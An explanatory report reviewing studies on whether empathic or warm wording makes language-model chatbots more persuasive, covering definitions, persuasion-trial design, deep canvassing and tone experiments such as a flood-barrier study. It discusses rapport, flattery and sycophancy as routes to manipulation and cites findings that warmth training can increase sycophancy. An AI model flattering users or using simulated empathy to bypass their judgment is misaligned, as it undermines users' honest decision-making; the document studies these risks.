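# Does expressed empathy make language models more persuasive?

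## What do empathy, rapport and persuasion mean here?

Expressed empathy is language that signals understanding of a person's feelings, or concern for them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce it easily, and some companies train for it. OpenAI wants its models to be "empathetic", and companion services such as Replika design theirs for friendship and romance. These models can also change people's minds. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that, in experiments, a short conversation with a model that argues for a political position moves opinion by around ten points on a hundred-point scale. The question here is whether a model that responds to someone's feelings while it argues changes more minds than a model that only argues.

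Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she opposes a plan to charge drivers for entering her city centre. She drives her father to hospital there twice a week, and she is worn out. A neutral reply might be: "Carers who drive a patient to hospital can register for an exemption. With fewer cars on the road, the trip should also take less time." A warm reply might include the same two sentences, but start with "Two hospital trips a week is a lot to carry, and I can see why a new charge feels like one more thing working against you and your dad" and end with "How is he doing?"

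Both replies give her the same two reasons to drop her objection, in the same words. The warm one also expresses validation and concern, is longer, and ends with a question. If a large group of people who read the warm reply ended up more favorable to the charge than a similar group who read the neutral one, these differences would be the likely cause, but it would still be unclear which of them mattered.

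### Empathy, warmth and rapport

Psychologists usually distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another person thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Both definitions are hard to apply to chatbots, because nobody can trust what a chatbot says about its inner life. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), a scale and dataset for rating chatbots, therefore covers only what the user can observe. On this scale, affective understanding means that the user sees behaviour that fits her emotions, and cognitive understanding means that the reply shows a grasp of her reasons and situation, for example by paraphrasing them. The paper treats whether anything inside the model matches her feelings as irrelevant to the measure.

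Other researchers score the text itself. Several groups use a coding scheme called EPITOME, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Coders look for emotional reactions (warmth, concern), interpretations (signs of understanding what the other person is going through) and explorations (asking to learn more). The warm reply above contains all three. "A lot to carry" is an emotional reaction, "I can see why" begins an interpretation, and the closing question is an exploration.

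Empathic wording makes readers more likely to feel understood, but it does not guarantee that they will. When Suh and colleagues had 109 office workers rate their own conversations with language models, the ratings varied considerably from person to person, and one poor reply could lower the score of a whole conversation. A language model predicting these ratings on a five-level scale was right just under half the time. Careful experiments therefore include a manipulation check, a question that shows whether participants noticed the difference in tone. If they did not, we can learn little about empathy from a finding of "no effect".

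Warmth is a broader idea. According to the stereotype content model in social psychology, people judge each other on warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they are capable). *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) applies the theory to chatbots, defining a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer good intentions. This definition also doesn't depend on what the model feels.

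A model can seem warm without showing any empathy. In a tone experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), the warm assistant opened with stock praise such as "Great question" and scattered emojis through its answers. This is friendly but shows no understanding of anyone's feelings, so results from such an experiment are only loosely relevant to empathy.

The distinctions seem to matter to users. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, told a chatbot to display minimal, medium or maximal levels of each quality, and asked 115 people, with an average age of 21, for their impressions. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same step raised it by 0.6 for warmth and 0.5 for cognitive empathy. Affective empathy made no detectable difference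 to trust, although it did make the chatbot seem more human. The gap between competence and the other qualities is probably due partly to the set-up, since a chatbot told to be minimally competent is easy to distrust. The experiment collected only ratings and did not measure whether anyone changed a belief.

Rapport, unlike warmth, is a property of an exchange rather than a single message. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) applies to chatbots a 1990 definition by the psychologists Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, "mutual attention, positivity, and coordination". The word "mutual" is awkward for a chatbot. In practice, researchers ask whether the human felt a connection and don't assess the chatbot's side.

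### Persuasion, manipulation and reliance

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed account of how AI persuades. It defines persuasion as influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. It treats coercion, which works by threats and other irresistible incentives, and exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances, as separate kinds of influence. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation, which includes deception, exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

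El-Sayed and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from how the influence works. Manipulation wrongs a person by bypassing her judgment, even if she ends up no worse off. Outcome harm comes from the results of the influence, and honest arguments can cause it too. In one of their examples, sound reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to an ingredient.

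In this scheme, expressed empathy falls under "trust and rapport", one of six mechanisms of persuasion. The features that contribute to this mechanism are politeness, claims of shared interests, mirroring, flattery, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth) and "relational statements", which include simulated empathy. Simulated emotion, though closely related, falls under a different mechanism, anthropomorphism. El-Sayed and colleagues rank trust and rapport as an intermediate risk of process harm, below deception and manipulative strategies such as gaslighting, and above personalisation, but they note that the ordering "is not an exact science".

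They give two reasons for the middle rank. The first is that AI systems have no emotions or bonds, so rapport-seeking language always risks creating an illusion. This reason depends on a claim about what models feel, unlike the measurements of empathy described above. The second is that rapport helps both honest and dishonest persuasion, because people are more open to good arguments from someone they trust, but that person can also manipulate them more easily.

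The second reason makes the warm reply about the driving charge hard to classify. Perhaps the woman feels understood, relaxes, and properly considers the exemption for the first time, which looks like rational persuasion with a considerate opening. Or perhaps she likes the chatbot and goes along with it without weighing the exemption, which is closer to manipulation. The wording and the change in her opinion are the same in both cases, and only how she reached her new opinion differs. Researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

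The taxonomy is also only limited evidence that rapport persuades. El-Sayed and colleagues drew their mechanisms from a literature review and expert workshops, and much of what they cite under trust and rapport is about liking. People receive polite systems more favourably, enjoy being mirrored, and think better of an interaction after flattery. El-Sayed and colleagues also cite the psychologist Robert Cialdini's observation that people more readily agree to requests from someone they like, but this concerns requests between humans and doesn't show whether a sympathetic chatbot changes beliefs.

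Yazan and colleagues distinguish reliance, which they define as following the AI's advice in a decision, from persuasion, a change in attitude. Their participants read about a fictional city with a flooding problem, saw experts recommend a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier, and decided whether to approve it. They then talked to an assistant that presented counterarguments, and decided again. The study counted a shift in confidence in the experts as persuasion and a change of decision as reliance. Someone can follow a chatbot's advice without changing her opinion, for example because checking the advice is too much trouble.

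### How to read a persuasion trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest sets of persuasion trials, with nearly 77,000 participants in the United Kingdom. Their basic design is typical. Participants rate their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned either to talk to a model instructed to argue for one side or to join a control group, which has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rates the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. If the first group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 percentage points.

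A simple before-and-after comparison would be less trustworthy, because answers drift on their own. People have second thoughts, and those who gave an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second. The control group drifts in the same way, so subtracting its average removes the drift. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike except for chance differences, which shrink as the groups grow. The first measurement still makes the estimate more precise, because it shows where each person started.

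An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8, or that one person in five moved by 40 and the rest didn't move. Percentages are also easy to confuse with percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with the model GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model had written, a difference of 2.94 percentage points.

The meaning of a result also depends on the control group. In a later study of political action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave the control group a chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave theirs information cards that already favoured one side. An effect of zero would mean no persuasion in the first study, but in the second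 it would mean that the AI was no more persuasive than one-sided reading.

The main comparison for measuring empathy's effect is between a warm model and a neutral model that makes the same arguments. Suppose the control group stays at 50, the neutral model brings its group to 58, and the warm model brings another group to 60. The warm model's persuasive effect is 10 points, but empathy accounts for only 2 of them. Someone who compared the warm model only with the control group would wrongly attribute all 10 to empathy. Detecting a difference of 2 points also takes far more participants than detecting a difference of 10.

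### Two ways to make a model warm

The quickest way to make a model warm is through a system prompt, a block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. For example, the developer might instruct the model to validate the user's feelings and keep the facts unchanged. This doesn't change the model itself, so the old tone returns when the instructions are deleted.

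In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and train it further on examples or feedback, which adjusts the internal numbers that determine its replies. Ibrahim and colleagues took real chatbot conversations containing 3,667 model replies, had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its meaning, and trained five models on the rewritten versions. The trained models were warm without being asked to be. Their warmth scores rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off.

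The effects of warmth can depend on whether it comes from a prompt or from training. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the same warmth instructions into a system prompt for three of the models, the side effects on accuracy were similar in kind to those of training, but smaller and less consistent. Yazan and colleagues and Kadambi and colleagues both set their chatbots' tone by prompt, whereas the tone of commercial products comes at least partly from post-training, so findings about prompted warmth may not transfer to trained warmth.

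### Liking, believing and acting

How people rate a model, what they believe after talking to it and what they then do are separate outcomes, and a study can measure any one without the others. The woman in the example might find the chatbot kind but still oppose the charge, or come to support the charge but do nothing to help it pass. Akbulut and colleagues measured all three outcomes. In their public policy task, participants gave their position on a 0–100 scale before and after a conversation. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment to a non-profit (both the non-profit and the donation were invented, which participants learned only later). Finally, they rated the model on qualities such as knowledge and helpfulness.

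Empathy might raise trust, trust might change belief, and belief might lead to action, but each link needs its own evidence. Researchers call the part of an effect that runs through an intermediate step mediation. Some of the links look weak. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and personality altered trust and empathy but produced no consistent change in donations. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a combination changed attitudes and how many petition signatures it won. Fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate link, but the result makes it unsafe to infer what people will do from what they say they believe, let alone from how much they liked the chatbot.

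## Why might empathy persuade, and does it when people use it?

There are good reasons to expect a sympathetic speaker to change either more or fewer minds than a neutral one. These reasons lead to different predictions, so experiments can test them separately.

### How empathy could help

The most familiar idea is that people use liking as a shortcut. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* outlines the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people weigh a message carefully only when they are motivated and able to (the central route). Otherwise they rely on easy cues, such as how much they like or trust the speaker (the peripheral route). Someone half-reading a chatbot's reply on her phone might feel that it is on her side and agree without examining its reasons closely.

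If this is how empathy works, it should help most when people are distracted or don't care much about the issue, and it should help weak arguments as well as strong ones. Its effects should also fade fairly quickly, because attitudes formed without much thought tend not to last. But warmth might make people more willing to think about the arguments, which would make strong ones more persuasive and weak ones less so. Researchers could have a warm model and a neutral model each make strong and weak arguments, to learn whether people like the woman who opposes the driving charge are considering the exemption or just going along with a chatbot they like.

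Empathy might also lower people's defences. Kalla and Broockman (2020) argue in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Changing your mind means admitting you were wrong, and being easy to persuade feels like being easy to manipulate. So people come up with objections, aloud or in their heads. A listener who asks for their view and doesn't condemn it makes conceding a point less painful. If this is right, people should raise fewer objections with a warm model than with a neutral one. The benefit should be largest for people who start out opposed, on issues that matter to their sense of who they are.

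A kind chatbot might persuade by keeping people talking, so that they read more of its arguments. If so, warm conversations should run longer, and the advantage should disappear once researchers fix the number of messages. But extra turns seem to add little persuasion by themselves. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and skilled humans argue about British policy issues by text. When the AI was held to roughly the message length and writing speed of elite debaters, people stayed almost as long (6.4 turns on average instead of 6.5), but its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points. It then did no better than debaters the researchers had coached, whose conversations averaged only 4.7 turns. All these participants were paid, however, and a pleasant tone may matter more outside a study, where people leave when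 they get bored.

Finally, people may tell a sympathetic listener more, which helps the listener choose arguments. The exemption for carers is a good argument for the woman in the example only because she mentioned driving her father to hospital. If this route matters, people should reveal more to a warm model, and the model should use what they reveal. Its advantage over a less warm model should vanish when both have to use arguments that the researchers wrote in advance. An experiment that holds the arguments constant to isolate tone therefore can't detect this route.

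Tailoring alone did not increase persuasion in at least one test. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* had GPT-4 write messages about immigration or schools. Messages customised to the reader's background and views did no better than a single basic argument, and neither did longer conversations with the model, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. But the customisation relied on survey answers, which are a cruder guide than a worry that someone volunteers. Disclosures may be most useful for giving practical help, such as GPT-4's recommendations of specific vegan brands or universities in another study. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) names this kind of help as a main source of GPT-4's persuasiveness there. The human persuaders in that study were better at asking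 questions to learn about the participant, but they wrote only two sentences for every eight of GPT-4's, so the comparison can't show how much the questions helped.

### How it could backfire

Warmth could make a speaker seem less capable. People may assume that a chatbot that dwells on their feelings has little else to offer. If so, they should rate a warm model as less competent, and warmth should hurt its persuasiveness most on technical questions, where competence matters. Even a modest drop in perceived competence could matter, because competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues. If trust rises evenly along both scales, a drop of about a quarter of the competence scale would cancel the trust gained from a warm tone.

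Concern can also look like a sales technique. When a stranger asks after your father and then explains why you should support a new charge, you may wonder whether the question was sincere. Kalla and Broockman note that people find arguments threatening partly because they can see that someone is trying to persuade them. Conspicuous kindness might make the attempt more obvious. To test this, researchers could tell half the participants that the model has instructions to argue for one side. If suspicion weakens the effect of empathy, the same warm words should add less to persuasion, or even reduce it, among the participants who were told.

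The third risk is that sympathetic sentences dilute the argument. Readers who have to pick out the reasons from the sympathy may find the whole case weaker. If so, neutral padding of the same length should weaken it just as much. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, persuasion was more closely associated with the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation than with the number of words. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that replacing a fact with sympathy reduces persuasion more than adding a kind sentence to an otherwise unchanged reply.

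Several of these things can happen at once. If an experiment finds no average effect, warmth may have done nothing, or it may have relaxed some people and irritated others.

### Deep canvassing

Some of the best field evidence from human persuaders comes from deep canvassing, in which a campaigner starts by asking about the other person's views and experiences and listens without judgment. Researchers have since prompted chatbots to do the same. The method needed a sound test because *Science* had retracted an earlier article about the canvassing done by the Los Angeles LGBT Center, one of the method's pioneers.

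Broockman and Kalla (2016) ran a field experiment in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. They recruited 1,825 registered voters to what looked like an unrelated series of surveys and randomly assigned them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Across the two groups, 501 people came to the door. In the conversations about transgender people, which took about ten minutes, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and asked about a time when others had judged the voter for being different. They then encouraged the voter to see a parallel with what transgender people go through.

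Afterwards, these voters rated transgender people about 10 points higher than the recycling group did on a "feeling thermometer", a survey scale for how favourably people feel towards a group. The difference remained three months later. The conversation also raised support for the anti-discrimination law by 0.36 points on a scale from −3 to +3, once the survey explained what "transgender" meant, and this gain persisted after voters saw an attack advertisement.

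That is an impressive result for ten minutes with a stranger, but the study provides little evidence about which part of the conversation produced it. Broockman and Kalla write that they can't be certain it was perspective-taking. Much of the empathy also differed from the kind this report examines. The canvassers wanted voters to feel for transgender people, whereas a chatbot that expresses empathy shows concern for the person it is talking to.

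The 2020 paper by Kalla and Broockman comes closer to identifying which part of a canvassing conversation persuades people. In its three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters. The first experiment, on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections and reached 2,374 people at their doors. In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's view, swapped stories, corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported more welcoming policies. The stories were about immigrants they knew and times when someone had shown them compassion. Canvassers tried to show that they were curious and had not come to judge. A shorter version left out the exchange of stories but kept the rest, and a comparison group had a brief chat about something else.

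The full version improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, were 30 points on a 100-point scale, the effect would be 2.4 points. This average includes people who opened the door but declined to talk, so the effect on those who did talk was larger. The share of welcoming policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The shorter version had no detectable effect.

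The shorter version removed the canvasser's stories as well as voters' chance to tell theirs, and its conversations averaged 5 minutes instead of 11. Any of these changes could have caused the drop, so we can't conclude that listening made the difference.

Kalla and Broockman's second experiment, on transgender people, suggests that drawing out the voter's own experiences may not be essential. In one condition, canvassers showed a video in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet, until other customers stepped in. In the other, they also exchanged personal stories with the voter. Voters told a story of their own in 12% of conversations in the first condition and 69% in the second, yet both versions worked, with no significant difference between them. However, the estimate of the difference was imprecise, and canvassers avoided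 judgment in both conditions. In a third experiment, canvassers exchanged stories with voters by telephone, and the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, about half as large as in person.

### Listening on its own

*Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025) tested storytelling and listening separately. In the study, 1,485 Americans had video conversations of about ten minutes with professional canvassers, again about unauthorised immigration. In each conversation, the canvasser was randomly assigned to tell a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant, to practise high-quality, non-judgmental listening, to do both, or to do neither.

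The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and both effects were still present five weeks later. Good listening gave people a better impression of the canvasser and led them to think more about what they heard. *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Varsity, adds that listening also made them less defensive. But the story was just as persuasive without good listening.

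This finding weakens the case for the theories that empathy persuades. Listening produced the first step of the shortcut route (a better opinion of the speaker) and, if the newspaper's account is right, of the defensiveness route too, but attitudes did not change. Given this finding, when Kalla and Broockman's canvassers stopped exchanging stories in the earlier experiments, the effect probably disappeared more because they no longer told their own stories than because they no longer listened sympathetically. Roni Porat, one of the researchers on the 2025 study, similarly says in Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* that the role of listening in changing minds "may be more limited than previously thought".

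The experiment is better evidence against a large benefit from good listening than against a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, about 370 people heard the story with good listening and 370 heard it without. A comparison of that size has a margin of error of roughly 0.14 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's starting attitudes can narrow this a good deal, but the doorstep conversations about immigration had a total effect of only 0.08. The experiment also compared good listening with ordinary conversation, not with open contempt, which may well do harm.

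Text conversations show a similar pattern. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked their human persuaders what approach they had used. In 71% of conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so those who preferred facts may have differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate listening from storytelling.

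### Do people resist a chatbot in the first place?

Empathy can persuade by lowering defensiveness only if people are defensive to begin with, and they may be less so with a chatbot. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model argued against their initial position. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to another person, although the model wrote all the replies.

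People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind, which makes arguing with it seem pointless. People who do argue come up with new reasons for what they already think, and so become more convinced of it.

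Three variations support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and also when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. If people had simply trusted machines more, the advantage should have remained in that case too.

The effect may not extend to every subject. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes another study, in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories and other dubious ideas equally well whether people thought it was a machine or a person. This may be because people can test a conspiracy theory against evidence, while they can easily defend a preference for morning exercise with whatever reasons come to mind.

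If Tomaino is right, empathy can help a chatbot less than it helps a canvasser, at least by reducing open argument. But people probably still resist silently on some topics. Few people's self-image depends on when they exercise, but on immigration or religion, someone might not argue with a machine because it seems pointless, and still reject everything it says. Empathy could reduce that kind of resistance even if people typed just as many objections.

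Empathy could also make people argue more. Open-minded people say things like "I can see why", and Kadambi and colleagues found that affective empathy made a chatbot seem more human. If a sympathetic chatbot seems more open to persuasion, people may think it worth arguing with, which would make them less passive and so harder to persuade. Researchers could test this by asking participants in warm and neutral conditions whether they thought they could change the chatbot's mind, and by counting their objections.

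### Liking the words, preferring a person

The shortcut route has its own difficulty when the speaker is a machine. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger discuss experiments in which people could choose to receive empathy from a human or an AI. People tended to choose the human, even though they rated the AI's responses as more empathetic and said these made them feel more heard and cared for. The AI usually scored higher even than trained crisis responders.

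Effort may be part of the reason. Wenger, drawing on work by the psychologist Anat Perry, says that a person who comforts you uses emotional resources, which shows that you matter to them. An AI uses no such resources. Participants still rated the AI's responses as more effortful, and it is unclear whether they believed this or were judging the text as if a person had written it. But perceived effort was more strongly linked to perceived empathy when the writer was human.

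Empathy may persuade through a shortcut in which people go along with a speaker because they like it. Liking only the message may not have the same effect. Someone can admire a well-written sentence of sympathy without changing their view on road charges. High ratings for AI-written empathy are therefore weak evidence that it persuades. The preference for empathy from humans doesn't prove that it fails, because participants were choosing where to get comfort rather than whom to believe, and someone already talking to a chatbot may have no human to talk to. Even if people did come to like the chatbot, that might not be enough to persuade them. In the experiment by Santoro and colleagues, canvassers made a better impression when they listened well, but they didn't change more minds.

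## Does a warmer tone change minds when the arguments stay the same?

The effect of empathy is hard to isolate in human canvassers, because those who listen well also tend to choose different words, tell different stories and stay longer on the doorstep. Researchers can control a chatbot more easily, by writing its arguments in advance and changing only the tone. Only a handful of experiments come close to this design, and most vary something slightly different from empathy. They show no general benefit from warmth, although two contain signs that it can sway people who are unsure.

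### The flood-barrier experiment

Yazan and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments. In their scenario, experts recommend a budget for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city, and an assistant then argues against them. They recruited 429 people in the United Kingdom and analysed 407, after excluding the rest for reasons such as failing an attention check. Because the city and the barrier were invented, participants had no existing opinions about them to defend.

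The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers wrote its counterarguments beforehand and told it to use the same ones with everyone. Each answer followed a template: a one-sentence reply, three bullet points, and a closing line encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. The assistant never told anyone to reject the budget. Participants also received a list of questions to ask, which kept their conversations similar.

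The assistant was neutral with half the participants and warm with the other half, praising their questions in one of three stock greetings and adding emojis to its answers. Separately, the researchers had it tailor its explanations to about half of each group, using the job, studies or hobbies that people had listed at the start. It said it was explaining the matter "based on your background in" nursing, for instance, and then used analogies and terms from that field. This produced four groups of 100 to 103 people each.

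Participants rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, so a larger fall in confidence meant more persuasion.

| Assistant | Confidence before | Confidence after | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not tailored | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 |
| Warm, not tailored | 66.6 | 62.6 | 4.0 |
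| Neutral, tailored | 67.3 | 62.9 | 4.4 |
| Warm, tailored | 68.7 | 60.5 | 8.2 |

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Every participant talked to an assistant, so there is no control group to show how much confidence would have drifted without one. But drift should affect all four groups about equally, so the differences between them are still informative.

### Why −7 is not the overall effect of warmth

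Yazan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results. It also adjusted for participants' personality, their experience with AI and their trust in the assistant. Leaving those adjustments aside, the model is:

fall in confidence = baseline − 7.16 × warm − 7.06 × tailored + 11.25 × (warm × tailored)

"Warm" equals 1 for a warm assistant and 0 for a neutral one, and "tailored" works the same way. The last term, called an interaction, counts only when the assistant is both warm and tailored, because otherwise at least one of the two numbers is 0.

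When the assistant doesn't tailor its explanations, the terms containing "tailored" are zero, and warmth makes the fall in confidence 7.16 points smaller. If warmth made no difference in this situation, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = .031). When the assistant does tailor its explanations, the interaction term is added, and warmth makes the fall about 4.1 points larger (−7.16 + 11.25). Warmth therefore made the assistant less persuasive without tailoring and more persuasive with it. The average of the two effects is about −1.5 points.

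Because the model includes an interaction, the −7.16 is the effect of warmth only when the other variable is zero. A table of results would label it simply "Warmth", so readers could easily mistake it for the effect of warmth in general.

The researchers also compared the group averages without adjusting for trust and got very similar figures: −7.7 points without tailoring, +4.0 with it, and −1.9 on average. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from −6.5 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with a moderate loss of persuasion, no effect, or a small gain. The 4-point gain with tailoring could also easily be chance, since its interval runs from −2.6 to 10.6.

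The average also has the weakness of describing an even mix of tailored and untailored assistants, which the researchers chose and real chatbots need not match. The −7 is more relevant to a chatbot that knows nothing about its user, and the +4 to one that remembers her job and hobbies, as some commercial products do. Still, no version of the assistant did better than the plain neutral one. The warm, tailored assistant came closest, at 3.6 points behind, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

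### What could explain the loss?

Trust doesn't seem to explain the effect of warmth. Participants rated how comfortable they felt relying on the assistant (emotional trust) and whether they found it honest and unbiased (which the researchers call competent trust). Warmth had no detectable effect on either rating. The part of warmth's effect that ran through trust was −0.007 in standardised units, compared with −0.150 for the rest. Participants gave these ratings after they had made up their minds, which is one of several reasons to be careful with this kind of analysis.

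None of the three items for competent trust measures whether participants thought the assistant was capable or knew its subject. Warmth may therefore have made the assistant seem less able, a possibility Yazan and colleagues mention. They cite earlier work in which smiling emoticons in formal settings made the sender seem less competent but no warmer, and a flood-risk budget is a fairly formal subject. They also suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, but they didn't ask participants whether they suspected one.

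Extra text diluting the arguments is a less likely explanation for why the warm tone reduced persuasion. The untailored answers averaged 97.6 words in the warm tone and 97.5 in the neutral tone. Tailoring added about 21 words per answer in both tones, but it reduced persuasion only when the tone was neutral. Perhaps a remark about someone's hobbies seems odder from a formal assistant than from a friendly one, but the researchers haven't tested this.

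The warm tone also made the answers easier to read. On a standard readability scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the untailored answers scored 34 in the warm tone and 26 in the neutral tone. When Yazan and colleagues added readability to their model, the estimated loss of persuasion from warmth shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant (p = .26). Adding length alone did not change the estimate. This doesn't show that readability caused the loss, since readability did not predict persuasion. A short greeting can also raise the readability score, so adjusting for readability may remove part of the effect being studied. But the bullet points were also a little easier to read in the warm tone, so GPT-5.4 did not word the same arguments in quite the same way.

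### How much weight can the result bear?

The sample was small. By the researchers' own calculation, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of warmth only if it was at least 0.20 in standardised units, or about 9.5 points. That is roughly as much as an entire conversation with a persuasive model shifts political opinions. Statistically significant effects in a study this small tend to be overestimates, so warmth probably reduced persuasion in the untailored condition by less than 7 points. The study would most likely have missed a real effect of 2 points in either direction. An 80% chance of detecting one would require about 4,500 people, if answers vary as much as they did here.

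The contrast in tone was also modest. Participants noticed the difference, rating the warm assistants 5.4 for warmth on a seven-point scale and the neutral ones 4.5, but even the neutral rating was above the midpoint. The experiment therefore compared a fairly friendly assistant with a friendlier one. Its warm assistants used praise and emojis rather than empathy, and Yazan and colleagues recommend that future experiments create warmth through empathy and responsiveness.

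The loss showed up in people's confidence but not in their decisions. Among participants who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, compared with 60% in the untailored group with the neutral assistant and 58% in the untailored group with the warm one. A shift of a few points in confidence may not be enough to change a yes-or-no decision.

### Tests that vary empathy itself

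In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Mateusz Oleksa (2026) tested something closer to empathy. Oleksa gave 108 people four moral dilemmas. In one, a junior accountant finds that her boss and mentor has been misreporting expenses. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (she should definitely stay silent) to 100 (she should definitely report it). A chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended an answer about 15 to 20 points away from theirs, which they could discuss with the chatbot before giving a final answer.

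In the warm condition, the chatbot addressed the participant as "you" and used caring language. It was told that being warm did not mean agreeing. In the neutral condition, it wrote impersonally and did not mention anyone's emotions. In a third condition, it used "we" and "us", as if it and the participant were working through the problem together. The direction of the advice was the same in all three conditions, but the chatbot composed its own arguments.

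Oleksa measured how far people moved toward the chatbot's recommendation. On average, they moved 26% of the way with the warm chatbot, 19% with the neutral one and 14% with the one that said "we". These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .25). On the original scale, people moved only a little over 1 point more with the warm chatbot than with the neutral one. With 37 people in each of those two groups, the data are consistent with anything from about 1.5 points less movement with the warm chatbot to about 4 points more.

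Participants also didn't notice the warmth, rating the warm chatbot 4.0 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.4. One likely reason is that current models sound personable even when told to be neutral, which would also explain the fairly warm ratings for the neutral assistant in the flood-barrier experiment. Another is that participants rated warmth only after all four dilemmas. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a warm prompt, but provides little evidence about the effect of feeling cared for.

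The warm prompt led people to talk more, with a median of 3 conversational turns compared with 1 for the neutral chatbot. But people who took more turns did not move further towards the chatbot's recommendation. This is further evidence against the idea that a kind chatbot persuades by keeping people in the conversation.

In a small pilot for the thesis, the chatbot never changed its recommendation, whatever the participant said, and people moved away from its advice in about 27% of trials. One participant wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too". Another complained that the chatbots "tried to be agreeable, but then didn't move from their value". Oleksa then let the chatbot shift by up to 5 points when someone raised a new consideration. The pilot suggests that sympathetic language might backfire by creating an expectation of give and take, which a model instructed to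 argue for one side can't easily meet.

### Vaccine advice

An older experiment in Belgium added and removed empathetic phrases more precisely. For *The Effects of Expressing Empathy/Autonomy Support Using a COVID-19 Vaccination Chatbot* (2023), Trzebiński, Claessens and colleagues had 196 unvaccinated adults ask a chatbot their questions in the spring of 2021. The chatbot matched each question to one of a fixed set of answers, unlike a large language model, so the researchers could add the phrases for one group and remove them for the other without changing the information. But only about half the chatbot's replies were correct, so the result is weak evidence about the fluent systems people use now.

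Some of the 17 phrases expressed understanding, such as "I understand your concern. This is ultimately about your own body." Others reminded people that the choice was theirs, and seven were praise, such as "Good question!"

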